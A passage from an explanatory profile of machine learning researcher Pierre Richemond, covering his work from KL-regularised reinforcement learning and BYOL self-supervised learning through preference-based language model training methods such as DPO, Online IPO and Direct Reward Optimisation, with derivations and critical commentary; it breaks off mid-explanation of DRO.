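# Pierre Harvey Richemond: career and research from Imperial College London to Google DeepMind and Cohere

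## How did Pierre Richemond get from Imperial College London to DeepMind?

Pierre Harvey Richemond is a machine learning researcher. He earned a PhD at Imperial College London, worked as a research scientist at DeepMind (later Google DeepMind), and by May 2026 was Head of Multimodal AI at Cohere, a company that builds language models for businesses. He is known mainly for two methods, both developed by large teams: BYOL (Bootstrap Your Own Latent, 2020), which trains a network on unlabelled images, and Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO, 2024), which trains language models on single rated answers. Before either, he wrote several papers at Imperial, mostly on reinforcement learning, and one of them contains the formula that DRO starts from.

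The affiliations on Richemond's papers date his career only roughly. Two papers from December 2017 list him at Imperial's Data Science Institute. The BYOL paper of June 2020 lists him at both DeepMind and Imperial, and the DRO paper of May 2024 lists him at Google DeepMind. According to his speaker biography for a May 2026 event of the AI Accelerator Institute, his doctoral research "centered on improving the efficiency of deep reinforcement learning systems", and he spent "over three years" at Google DeepMind before Cohere. His starting date at DeepMind remains unclear because nearly four years separate the BYOL and DRO papers and a double affiliation can mean several things. No record of his thesis's title, year or supervisor has been found, nor any first-hand account of his earlier education or how he entered the field.

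The oldest entry on the page for Pierre H. Richemond in dblp, a computer science bibliography, is a May 2017 paper, *Efficiently applying attention to sequential data with the Recurrent Discounted Attention unit* (Maginnis and Richemond, 2017). His co-author, Brendan Maginnis, was at Imperial's Institute of Security Science and Technology, but Richemond gave a private email address, so the paper does not clearly place him at Imperial yet. The paper modifies the Recurrent Weighted Average, then a new kind of recurrent network. Recurrent networks read a sequence one step at a time and carry a summary forward, and this one used a weighted average of everything read so far as its summary. Because the total weight only grows, each new input changes the average less, until new inputs barely affect it. Maginnis and Richemond shrank the accumulated total at every step by a learned factor between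 0 and 1, which lets the network forget. On a test made of 50 short copying tasks in a row, the modified unit passed 99% accuracy after 1,114 training steps. Two standard designs, the LSTM and the GRU, needed about 4,000 steps, and the Recurrent Weighted Average had not reached that accuracy after 10,000. The LSTM was still the best of the tested designs at predicting the next character of Wikipedia text.

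### Rewards, policies and a penalty for straying

By the end of that year the two had turned to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from the consequences of its actions. In each situation, the agent takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is a prompt, the actions are the possible answers, and the policy gives the probability of each answer.

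There are two old ways to find a good policy. Q-learning estimates a value for every action, the reward to expect after taking it, and then picks the action with the highest value. Policy gradient methods skip the table of values and adjust the probabilities directly, raising those of actions that brought high reward. Either way, an agent that chases reward alone tends to settle too early on whatever looked best at the start. A common remedy is to charge it for straying from a reference policy $\mu$, and the usual measure of straying is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

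$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}$$

It is zero when the two policies are equal and positive otherwise, and it is infinite if $\pi$ ever takes an action that $\mu$ rules out. KL-regularised reinforcement learning then means maximising the expected reward minus the divergence, with a weight $\tau$ that sets the price of straying:

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu)$$

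If the reference policy is uniform, the penalty amounts to a bonus for entropy, that is, for keeping one's choices spread out.

### The short proof

Earlier in 2017, John Schulman, Xi Chen and Pieter Abbeel had proved that policy gradients with an entropy bonus are equivalent to "soft" Q-learning, which replaces the maximum with a smooth average. In *A Short Variational Proof of Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q Learning*, Richemond and Maginnis (2017) explained this equivalence through convex duality, in which entropy and the softmax function are two descriptions of the same object. Their proof uses the Donsker-Varadhan formula, which physicists call the Gibbs variational principle.

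The derivation takes a few lines. Define a candidate policy by reweighting the reference policy, so that each action gains in proportion to the exponential of its reward:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\mu(y)\,e^{r(y)/\tau}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y \mu(y)\,e^{r(y)/\tau}$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of that policy, $r(y)=\tau\log Z+\tau\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\mu(y)}$. Put this into $J$. The two terms containing $\mu$ cancel, and what remains is

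$$J(\pi)=\tau\log Z-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$ at all. The second is never positive, and it vanishes only when $\pi=\pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the one best policy, and its score is the soft value function, written here for a situation $x$:

$$V^*(x)=\tau\log\sum_y \mu(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\tau}$$

Suppose there are two actions with reference probabilities of 0.5 each and rewards of 1 and 0, and that $\tau=1$. Then $Z=(e+1)/2\approx1.859$ and $V^*\approx0.620$, and the best policy gives the actions probabilities of about 0.731 and 0.269. Its expected reward is 0.731 and its penalty is 0.111, which gives the score of 0.620. Always choosing the better action has a reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.693, so it scores 0.307, less than the reference policy's 0.5. The best policy approaches always choosing the better action as $\tau$ shrinks, and approaches the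 reference policy as $\tau$ grows.

The proposition and its corollary, as printed in the paper, are missing the factor $\tau$ before the logarithm. This makes no difference at $\tau=1$, but at $\tau=2$ the printed version would put the best possible score in this example at 0.281, below the 0.5 that the unchanged reference policy scores. The correct value is 0.562. The error does not affect what follows, because the formula for $V^*$ that Richemond and Maginnis use later includes the factor.

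The argument so far covers a single decision, known as a bandit problem. For a sequence of decisions, an action's reward is replaced by that reward plus the discounted value of the situation it leads to, so $V^*$ appears on both sides of the equation. Richemond and Maginnis show that the equation still has one solution, because passing any two guesses at the value function through it reduces the maximum difference between them to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size, where $\gamma<1$ is the discount. They cite Brouwer's fixed point theorem here, but Banach's is the one that guarantees a unique solution. They call the argument rigorous for the bandit and heuristic in general. The equivalence covers the policy that both methods reach when trained to the optimum, but not how fast either reaches it.

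The paper adds an inequality to the theory. If rewards are bounded, a policy's expected reward is at most $\sqrt{2K\cdot\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi)}$ below that of the optimal policy, where $K$ depends on the range of the rewards. A policy with a small KL divergence from the optimal one therefore loses little reward. For rewards between 0 and 1, $K$ is 1/4. In the two-action example, the reference policy loses 0.231 and the bound is 0.236, so the bound is nearly exact in this case.

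### Policies that drift and spread

KL divergence doesn't depend on how similar two actions are. If one policy always turns a steering wheel by 10 degrees, its KL divergence from a policy that always turns it by 11 is infinite, and so is its divergence from one that always turns it by 90. The Wasserstein distance $W_2$ accounts for similarity by measuring how far probability must be moved to change one policy into the other, so the distances here are 1 and 80 degrees.

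In the same month Richemond and Maginnis (2017), in *On Wasserstein Reinforcement Learning and the Fokker-Planck Equation*, worked out what happens when this distance limits each update. With step size $h$, every new policy maximises the entropy-regularised reward minus $W_2^2(\pi,\pi_k)/2h$, where $\pi_k$ is the policy before the step. As the steps shrink towards zero, a theorem that Jordan, Kinderlehrer and Otto published in 1998 turns the sequence into a continuous flow, which obeys the Fokker-Planck equation (with $\tau$ here for the weight on entropy):

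$$\frac{\partial\pi}{\partial t}=-\nabla\cdot(\pi\nabla r)+\tau\,\Delta\pi$$

Physicists use this equation to describe particles that drift with a current while random collisions scatter them. Here, probability moves through the space of actions. The first term on the right moves it towards actions with more reward, and the second spreads it out. The two terms balance when the policy is proportional to $e^{r/\tau}$, which is also the optimum in the duality proof when the reference is uniform. For example, if the reward for action $a$ is $-a^2/2$, the policy converges to a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $\tau$.

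There is a version for a single particle as well: follow the slope of the reward and add Gaussian noise at each step. Richemond and Maginnis took this as a justification for the noise that practitioners were already adding to their gradients. (Their two equations for it have a minus sign before the slope, which would send the particle towards low reward; the Fokker-Planck equation requires a plus.)

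The result holds only for one-step problems with continuous actions and deterministic rewards, and the paper rightly calls the one-step assumption "strongly restrictive". Over many steps, the value of an action depends on what the agent does afterwards, so action values change as the policy changes. The paper identifies the multi-step case as the most urgent future work. It also notes that computing the optimal transport at every step takes a lot of computation and is numerically unstable, so the paper is more useful as an explanation than as a method.

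*Policy Optimization as Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (2018) presented the same idea at about the same time, and a footnote in it names the work of Richemond and Maginnis as parallel. It goes further on the practical side, with a particle-based algorithm and experiments on several reinforcement learning tasks. A later algorithm, *Wasserstein Policy Optimization*, approximates the flow by projecting it onto the weights of a neural network, which yields a simple update rule for continuous actions. Theoretical work continued in May 2026 with *Global Convergence of Wasserstein Policy Gradient for Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*.

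### Learning from less play

His 2019 papers are closer to the thesis subject that his biography describes. Two from the first half of the year, written with Yike Guo of Imperial, are about training neural networks in general. Three from November are about sample efficiency, or how much experience an agent needs before it plays well. At the time, an agent could need hundreds of millions of frames of an Atari video game to reach human level.

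Richemond, Kolbeinsson and Guo (2019), in *Biologically inspired architectures for sample-efficient deep reinforcement learning*, asked whether an agent that learns from little play can also use a small network. They started from a data-efficient version of Rainbow, a strong Atari agent with roughly a million learned coefficients, and replaced its fully connected layers with factorised ones, which store a large block of coefficients as a combination of small blocks. Each agent played 100,000 steps of each game. With 400,000, 200,000 and 100,000 coefficients, the agents averaged 96%, 90% and 71% of Rainbow's score over 26 games. Changing the optimiser to K-FAC, which takes the curvature of the loss into account, raised the averages for the two smaller networks to 109% and 98%.

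Rainbow explores using noisy layers, which need twice as many coefficients as ordinary ones. In the same results, removing the noise without any factorisation gave 118%, more than any compressed network reached. The compression therefore probably lowered performance, though with three random seeds per game a gap of a few points may be chance. Fixing the first layer in advance with wavelet filters like those found in the visual cortex gave only 56%, on the few runs that resources allowed.

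The other two November papers came from Marta Sarrico, Andrea Agostinelli, Kai Arulkumaran and Anil Bharath, a group in Imperial's bioengineering department, with Richemond as fourth of the five authors on both. Both were about episodic control, in which an agent stores the situations it has met with the returns that followed, and judges a new situation by its nearest neighbours in memory. Such agents learned fast, but they explored crudely, by taking occasional random actions, and their memories were large.

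Sarrico, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019) dealt with exploration in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Maximum Entropy Mellowmax Episodic Control*. Their agent chooses actions with higher estimated values more often, and how much more often depends on the situation. It sets this balance using the "mellowmax" of the action values, which is the soft value function with a uniform reference policy and $1/\tau$ as its parameter. The paper cites the 2017 duality proof among earlier work on entropy regularisation. With the simpler of two memory designs, the average score rose from 3,896 to 11,610 at Q\*bert and from 4,178 to 6,968 at Ms. Pac-Man, but fell from 17 to 7 at Pong. Sarrico and colleagues tuned the mellowmax parameter separately for each game and reported the best setting, which makes the method look somewhat better than it is. They name sensitivity to this parameter as the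 method's main limitation.

Agostinelli, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019) tried to reduce the memory that episodic control needs in *Memory-Efficient Episodic Control Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Online k-means*. When a memory is full, the usual rule is to discard the least recently used entry. They instead merged each new situation into its nearest cluster and let every cluster slowly lose weight, so that new clusters could replace those the agent no longer visited. On simple control problems, this could match the usual rule with 10 to 20 times less memory. On five Atari games, it mostly helped with 10,000 entries per action, but with 100,000 the usual rule did better in eight of ten comparisons. They suspected that merging loses the distinction between situations that differ by only a few pixels.

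There is no record of how Richemond came to be hired, but one early sign of contact with DeepMind is the Wasserstein paper's closing thanks to Bilal Piot, a researcher there, for "interesting discussions on the subject". The acknowledgement does not show that these discussions led to the job. Piot later co-authored seven of the papers that dblp lists for Richemond between 2020 and 2024. The earliest of them, BYOL, came out seven months after the episodic control papers and lists Richemond fifth of fourteen authors.

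## What did he work on in self-supervised learning at DeepMind?

Self-supervised learning trains a network on unlabelled data by having it predict one part or view of the data from another. This avoids paying people to label millions of photographs. The network learns to turn each image into a list of numbers, called a representation, that captures what is in the picture. It then needs only a small labelled set to learn a particular task.

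A common approach in 2020 was to make two altered copies of a photograph, such as two crops with different colours, and train a network to give both the same representation. A network can do this perfectly by giving every image the same output, a failure called collapse that makes the representation useless. Contrastive methods, such as Google's SimCLR, prevent collapse by also pushing apart the representations of different photographs, known as negative pairs. To work well, these methods have to compare each image with many others, so training needs large batches or a store of earlier images.

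Grill, Strub and colleagues (2020) asked in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent* whether the negative pairs were necessary. Richemond is one of five authors marked as equal contributors. According to a note on the first page, the five are listed in random order, so his fifth place does not mean he did less of the work. The note does not list what each of them did.

### How BYOL works

BYOL grew out of an experiment with ResNet-50, a standard image network with 50 layers. A simple classifier using representations from a ResNet-50 with random weights picks the right one of 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, only 1.4% of the time. Grill and colleagues froze a random network and trained a second one to predict its outputs. Using the second network's representations raised the classifier's accuracy to 18.8%. BYOL repeats this training process continuously, with the improving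 network supplying its own new targets.

It uses two networks. The online network consists of an encoder, which turns an image into a representation of 2,048 numbers, a projector, which reduces these to 256, and a predictor. The target network has an encoder and a projector but no predictor. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Make two views of a photograph by random cropping, flipping, colour changes and blurring.
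2. Pass one view through the online network to get a prediction $q(z)$, and the other through the target network to get a projection $z'$.
3. Scale both to length 1 and take the squared distance between them as the loss. Then swap the views, repeat, and add the two losses.
4. Adjust the online weights $\theta$ to reduce the loss, treating the target's output as fixed. This is known as a stop-gradient.
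5. Move the target weights $\xi$ a little towards the online weights.

The loss and the target's update are

$$L=\left\|\frac{q(z)}{\|q(z)\|}-\frac{z'}{\|z'\|}\right\|^2=2-2\cos\big(q(z),z'\big),\qquad \xi\leftarrow m\,\xi+(1-m)\,\theta$$

The loss is 0 when the prediction and target point the same way and 2 when they are at right angles. The rate $m$ starts at 0.996, so the target initially moves 0.4% of the way to the online network at each step, and $m$ rises to 1 by the end of training. Only the encoder is used after training.

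The main test was linear evaluation, which freezes the encoder and trains a linear classifier on its representations of labeled images. With a ResNet-50, the classifier's first choice was right for 74.3% of ImageNet test images, a measure called top-1 accuracy. The best earlier self-supervised method had reached 73.0%, and SimCLR 69.3%. Training the same network with labels from the start gave 76.5%, or 78.9% in a stronger version. BYOL reached 79.6% with a larger network, a ResNet-200 of double width. Both BYOL results were records for self-supervised learning in June 2020.

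BYOL was also less sensitive than SimCLR to batch size and the choice of image alterations. Its accuracy held steady for batches of 256 to 4,096 images, whereas SimCLR's fell quickly as batches shrank. In a shorter training run, using random crops as the only alteration cut BYOL's accuracy from 72.5% to 59.4% and SimCLR's from 67.9% to 40.3%. Grill and colleagues attributed SimCLR's larger drop to the similar colours that two crops of one photograph usually have, which let a contrastive network tell photographs apart by colour and learn little else. BYOL still depends on alterations designed for photographs, and they acknowledged that sound, video and text would each need their own.

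### The batch normalisation dispute

BYOL doesn't collapse in practice, although nothing in its loss rules collapse out. Removing the predictor cut accuracy to 0.2%, and removing the moving target cut it to 0.3%, close to the 0.1% expected from guessing. But Grill and colleagues still reached 66.5% without the moving target when they made the predictor learn faster than the rest of the network. They concluded that the predictor probably has to stay close to the best possible one to prevent collapse.

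They offered a hypothesis for why this would help. The best predictor outputs the average target projection for a given online projection, so the remaining error is the variance of the target around that average. Discarding information from the online projection can't lower this variance, and a constant projection maximizes it. Collapse would then be a possible but unstable equilibrium of training.

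In 2020, Abe Fetterman and Josh Albrecht proposed a different explanation, that batch normalisation let BYOL compare images indirectly. This standard layer in image networks rescales each signal using its mean and spread over the whole batch, so the output for one photograph depends on the others. Yuandong Tian and colleagues put forward a similar interpretation. If they were right, BYOL still relied implicitly on negative pairs.

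Richemond, Grill and colleagues (2020) replied in October with *BYOL works even without batch statistics*. Richemond is listed first, but the same five people share first authorship, again in random order. They confirmed the critics' starting point that BYOL fails without batch normalisation, scoring 0.1%. BYOL also failed with layer normalisation, which normalises each image separately, although SimCLR reached 68.0% that way. But SimCLR scored 0.1% too when neither its encoder nor its projector had any normalisation, which suggests that normalisation layers do something besides compare images.

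They suspected that batch normalisation helped by correcting badly scaled signals, which are common in very deep networks before training. In BYOL, bad scaling affects both the predictions and the targets, because the network's own outputs serve as targets. To test this, they ran a single batch through the network, recorded the mean and spread of each signal, and used these to set the initial scales and offsets. Then they removed the normalisation layers and trained as usual. This made comparison between images impossible during training, but BYOL still reached 65.7% after 1,000 epochs (passes through the data).

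This was well short of 74.3%, so batch comparisons might still have explained the difference. In another run, they replaced batch normalisation with group normalisation, which rescales groups of signals within one image, and weight standardisation, which rescales the network's weights. Neither uses information about other images. With these replacements, BYOL reached 73.9% after 1,000 epochs.

The two runs show that BYOL doesn't need comparisons within a batch, either to avoid collapse or to perform well. Batch normalisation may still have a contrastive effect in ordinary BYOL, even if BYOL doesn't depend on it. The 73.9% run also used a different learning rate, weight decay and target update rate, so we can infer little about the size of any such effect from the remaining gap of 0.4 points. Why BYOL avoids collapse remained unexplained.

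### Two mathematical explanations

Richemond came back to the question as first author of a paper for the 2023 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Richemond, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *The Edge of Orthogonality*, simplified BYOL until linear algebra could handle it. They replaced the predictor with a single matrix $P$ and dropped the scaling to length 1. Let each row of $Z$ hold the online projection of one image in the batch, and each row of $Z'$ the target's projection of the same image. The best $P$ is then an ordinary linear regression:

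$$P^*=(Z^\top Z)^{-1}Z^\top Z',\qquad ZP^*=\Pi Z',\qquad \Pi=Z(Z^\top Z)^{-1}Z^\top$$

The orthogonal projection $\Pi$ keeps the part of $Z'$ that some combination of the online features can reproduce and removes the rest. The loss is the size of what it removes, $\|(I-\Pi)Z'\|^2$. If the online features collapsed while the target's still varied, $\Pi$ would remove almost all of $Z'$ and the loss would be high. The stop-gradient is essential because without it, training could also lower the loss by changing the targets, which leads to collapse.

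Richemond and colleagues prove that $\Pi$, which acts on the images in the batch, is a projection, and then treat the predictor $P$, which acts on features, as approximately a projection too. This does not follow in general. If the target's features were the online features with their axes rotated, the best predictor would be that rotation. They argue that the moving average keeps the two networks similar enough for the predictor to be nearly symmetric, as an orthogonal projection must be. Their measurements support this account. Over 100 epochs on ImageNet, the eigenvalues of the rescaled predictor moved towards 0 or 1, with a growing number going to 1, so the predictor preserved more directions. When they made the target follow the online network more closely, the predictor tended to end up further from orthogonal.

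Richemond and colleagues also used the theory to design predictors that need no training. Four formulas compute the predictor directly from each batch, and the best of them reached 68.8% after 100 epochs and 72.2% after 300. A trained linear predictor reached 67.6% and 71.5%. The two best formulas beat it only after they added a multiple of the identity matrix, which they justify as bringing the predictor closer to orthogonal. The original BYOL, with its nonlinear predictor, had reached 72.5% after 300 epochs, so the formulas are better seen as a test of the explanation than as an improvement on the method.

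*Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2022), which also appeared at ICML 2023, studies a related problem. An agent learns a representation of its situation by predicting the representation of its next situation. Again, the prediction is perfect if every situation has the same representation. Richemond is the third of the paper's sixteen authors, and he later worked on language models with three of the others, Yunhao Tang, Bilal Piot and Rémi Munos.

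Their setting is a world with finitely many situations, or states. Each row of a matrix $\Phi$ represents one state, and a matrix $P$ predicts the next state's row from the current one. They assume that $P$ is always the best predictor for the current $\Phi$, that $\Phi$ changes continuously, and that a stop-gradient holds the target fixed. The proof that collapse can't happen is short. Write $G$ for the derivative of the loss with respect to the product $\Phi P$. Because $P$ is optimal, $\Phi^\top G=0$. Gradient descent changes $\Phi$ at the rate $-GP^\top$, and therefore

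$$\Phi^\top\frac{d\Phi}{dt}=-\Phi^\top G\,P^\top=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d}{dt}\big(\Phi^\top\Phi\big)=0$$

The matrix $\Phi^\top\Phi$ determines the lengths of the columns of $\Phi$ and the angles between them. The columns can therefore rotate, but they can't shrink to zero, and columns that start out different can't merge.

A representation that doesn't collapse could still be useless. Tang and colleagues prove that training never reduces a measure of how much the representation captures about the world's transitions. This proof rests on stronger assumptions, including that moving from state A to state B is always as likely as moving from B to A. Even then, the measure may stop short of its maximum, as it does in their two-state example.

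When they removed the stop-gradient or added noise to the optimal predictor in simulations of 100 small, randomly generated worlds, the columns began to align, as the theory predicts. Representations partly collapsed with learning steps of realistic size, a case the proof excludes by assuming continuous change. They also tried an algorithm that predicts both forwards and backwards in time. On 30 tasks in a 3D environment, it did about as well overall as the forwards-only version, with large gains on some tasks and losses on others.

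In both papers, a nearly optimal predictor and a stop-gradient prevent collapse. This is consistent with the 66.5% accuracy that BYOL reached in 2020 with a fast-learning predictor and no moving-average target. In the 2023 paper, the moving average helps keep the predictor orthogonal, but the proof for reinforcement learning doesn't need it. Both analyses assume linear predictors, so neither proves that BYOL avoids collapse as people use it in practice.

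### Rare events, few labels and discrete data

Much of Richemond's other work at DeepMind was with Stephanie Chan, Felix Hill and Andrew Lampinen, and dealt with data in which a few things are common and most are rare. Words are the classic example, since by Zipf's law a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank. Richemond and three other equal contributors built three virtual environments with this skew for *Zipfian environments for Reinforcement Learning* (Chan, Lampinen and colleagues, 2022). In one task, an agent had to lift the object named in an instruction, out of three in a room. A standard agent did almost perfectly on the mix of objects it had trained on, but succeeded only 59% of the time with the rarest fifth. Having it also reconstruct what it saw and read raised this to 66%. A loss adapted from BYOL lowered it to 53%, possibly because the team had not tuned the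 image alterations to the task.

Skew also proved useful for in-context learning, the ability of a language model to pick up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) looked for the cause of this ability in the training data. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, on sequences of handwritten characters and their labels. The ability emerged when there were many rare characters and the same character tended to recur within a sequence, as a rare word does within a document. Models that learned in context were usually worse at remembering labels from training. But when character frequencies were about as skewed as word frequencies in natural language, one model could learn new characters from context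 and still remember the common ones. Recurrent networks of the same size did not learn in context from the same data. Richemond is sixth of the paper's eight authors.

*SemPPL* (Bošnjak, Richemond and colleagues, 2023), on which he is second of ten authors, returns to images and to negative pairs. It keeps BYOL's online and target networks but also uses labels for a few of the images. It predicts labels for the others from their nearest labelled neighbours, then trains the network to give similar representations to images with the same label, real or predicted. SemPPL reached 68.5% accuracy with labels for 1% of ImageNet and 76.0% with labels for 10%. The best earlier results with the same network were 67.2% and 75.5%, and BYOL's were 53.2% and 68.8%, although BYOL used labels only after its self-supervised training.

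A short theoretical note went in another direction. Diffusion models generate images by starting from noise and removing it step by step, which suits continuous values such as pixel brightness but not a choice between words. Richemond, Dieleman and Doucet (2022), in *Categorical SDEs with Simplex Diffusion*, proposed to add and remove noise on the simplex, the set of all probability distributions over the possible choices. They gave each choice a random process that economists use to model interest rates,

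$$dY_i=b(\alpha_i-Y_i)\,dt+\sqrt{2bY_i}\,dW_i$$

and divided by the total so that the values sum to 1. The first term pulls $Y_i$ back towards its long-run average $\alpha_i$, and the second adds noise that shrinks as $Y_i$ approaches zero, which keeps it from going negative. In the long run the result follows a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over probabilities. The note reports no trained model, and it warns that with many choices, as in a language model's vocabulary, the noise can bury the correct one. *Diffusion on the Probability Simplex* (2023) points out another drawback, that the distribution is Dirichlet only in the limit and not along the way.

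Four years later, the general idea works on text and code. In *Simplex Diffusion Models*, Deschenaux, Galashov and colleagues (2026), including Arnaud Doucet but not Richemond, use a Dirichlet distribution throughout the noising process. Their model solved 49.0% of a set of maths problems by writing code, compared with 45.8% for the best rival diffusion models and 62.6% for an ordinary model that writes one token at a time. They cite the 2022 note among earlier work on the simplex, but name Dirichlet Flow Matching as the method closest to their own.

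Richemond also co-wrote *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues, 2024), the report on Google DeepMind's SIMA project. The report lists its more than 90 authors alphabetically, so the order does not indicate his role. SIMA is an agent that follows written instructions in video games and other 3D environments. It receives only the instruction and the image on the screen, and it acts through keyboard and mouse, as a human player would. The 2024 version could carry out short tasks in a range of games. Its successor, described in *SIMA 2* (2025), can hold a conversation and complete complex tasks in environments it has not seen before, but it still has trouble with very long tasks.

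## What did he contribute to training language models on human feedback?

A model that has only learned to predict text doesn't reliably give answers that people find helpful. The usual remedy is to collect preference data, meaning prompts with two answers each and a human judgement of which is better, and train the model on it. In the first half of 2024, Richemond co-wrote three Google DeepMind papers on training with human feedback. Two are about preference data, and he is a middle author on both. He is first author of the third, which introduced DRO, a training method that needs only one rated answer per prompt.

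### From reward models to DPO

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses preference data in two stages. The first stage trains a network, called a reward model, to give each answer a score $r$ that matches people's choices. This usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, in which people prefer answer $y$ to answer $y'$ with probability $\sigma(r(y)-r(y'))$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. An answer that scores one point higher than another therefore has a 73% chance of being preferred. The second stage trains the language model by KL-regularised reinforcement learning, with these scores as the reward. This takes a lot of computation because the language model must keep generating new answers.

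In 2023 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues found a shortcut, Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO). It uses the identity at the centre of the 2017 duality proof, that an answer's reward equals $V^*(x)+\tau\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$, with $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference policy. Both answers in a pair have the same prompt, so $V^*(x)$ cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. With $y_w$ for the preferred answer and $y_l$ for the other, the difference in reward is

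$$z=\tau\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

DPO minimises $\log(1+e^{-z})$ over the recorded pairs. It needs no separate reward model and no new answers, and the recorded answers can come from any model. But *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) notes that lowering the DPO loss doesn't guarantee a higher expected reward.

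### One family of losses

Two similar methods, SLiC and IPO, appeared around the same time. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) showed that all three minimise the average of $f(z)$ and differ only in $f$. Richemond is the seventh of the paper's ten authors.

| Method | $f(z)$ | Effect on a pair when $z$ is already large |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | $\log(1+e^{-z})$ | keeps raising $z$, ever more weakly |
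| SLiC | $\max(0,\,1-z)$ | no further change above 1 |
| IPO | $(z-1)^2$ | pulls $z$ back towards 1 |

These are the logistic, hinge and squared losses, which statisticians have long used to train classifiers. They apply here because picking the better of two answers is a classification problem with two classes. Other classification losses therefore give new training methods, and Tang and colleagues tried three.

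The differences in the last column matter most when raters always prefer the same answer. DPO then drives that answer's probability towards 1, even though its derivation starts from a penalty meant to prevent this. Early in training, when $z$ is near 0, DPO and IPO differ only in how strongly they keep the policy close to the reference. Tang and colleagues show that this strength depends on $|f''(0)/f'(0)|$, which is 1/2 for DPO and 1 for IPO, so DPO needs about twice the $\tau$ for the same effect.

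This constraint on the policy depends on the recorded answers, whereas the KL divergence used in a KL penalty depends on the answers the current policy would give. When Tang and colleagues trained models to summarise text, the two measures rose together under strong regularisation, but the correlation weakened once the policy had moved far from the reference.

They also scored the summaries with an 11-billion-parameter preference model. With every loss, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. The losses reached about the same peak win rate at similar divergences, although the best $\tau$ varied. On this task, tuning $\tau$ therefore mattered more than choosing between DPO, SLiC and IPO.

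### Learning from fresh answers

Offline training also can't correct answers unlike any in the dataset, which the policy starts to give as it changes. In *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, including Richemond as seventh of thirteen authors, studied training on new answers instead. In their Online IPO, the current policy writes two answers to each prompt, and a separately trained preference model estimates the probability that the first is better. The IPO loss is computed with each answer in turn as the preferred one, weighted by the estimated probability that it is better.

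Their main result links this procedure to game theory. Suppose two policies answer the same prompt, and each earns the probability that its answer is preferred, minus a penalty for its own KL divergence from the reference. At a Nash equilibrium, neither can gain by changing. Calandriello and colleagues prove that the policy Online IPO converges to, if it converges, is the equilibrium of this game:

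$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{p(y\succ\pi)}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $p(y\succ\pi)$ is the probability that people prefer $y$ to an answer from the policy. The formula is the KL-regularised optimum with this probability in place of the reward. On average, each update points in the same direction as in self-play, where a policy trains against a copy of itself. The result doesn't assume the Bradley-Terry model, so it covers circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, which no set of scores can represent.

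The experiments used a 770-million-parameter policy to summarise articles and Google's PaLM 2 model to judge the summaries. Online IPO won 60.8% of comparisons against online versions of both DPO and SLiC, and 79.1% against RLHF with a reward model. The last figure probably overstates its advantage, because the team selected the RLHF model after 10,000 training steps, then picked the best version of each other method from up to 30,000 steps by testing it against that model. A variant called IPO-MD, which mixes the reference policy into the policy that generates the answers, did about as well as Online IPO. Calandriello and colleagues acknowledge that one task and one small model are a narrow basis for conclusions.

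Those comparisons were all between online methods, so they don't measure the benefit of fresh answers. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang (2026) studied why repeated rounds of DPO generally beat a single offline run and found that the explicit preference model was a key factor. Online IPO also uses such a model, so fresh answers may not explain all of the gains over offline training.

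### Direct Reward Optimisation

Both papers still depend on people comparing pairs of answers. In *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024) set out to remove that requirement. Richemond, Yunhao Tang, Rémi Munos and Bilal Piot are marked as equal contributors, and Richemond and Piot are the contact authors. The other authors include Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar, who led the work on IPO, and Rafailov.

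Richemond and colleagues base their case on the cost of collecting data. Paid raters generally compare pairs of answers, which gets harder as models improve and both answers are good. Chatbot users see one answer and may click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers argue that such single-trajectory data could be orders of magnitude more plentiful than paired comparisons.

With only one answer per prompt, there is no second reward to subtract, so $V^*(x)$ no longer cancels. DRO learns it with a second network. Write $\rho(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$ for how much likelier the policy makes an answer than the reference does, on a log scale. The loss is half the mean squared error in the identity behind DPO:

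$$L(\pi,V)=\frac12\,\mathbb{E}\left[\big(r(x,y)-V(x)-\tau\rho(x,y)\big)^2\right]$$

The average runs over the recorded prompts and answers. Call the policy that produced those answers $\pi_{\text{data}}$; it can be unknown.

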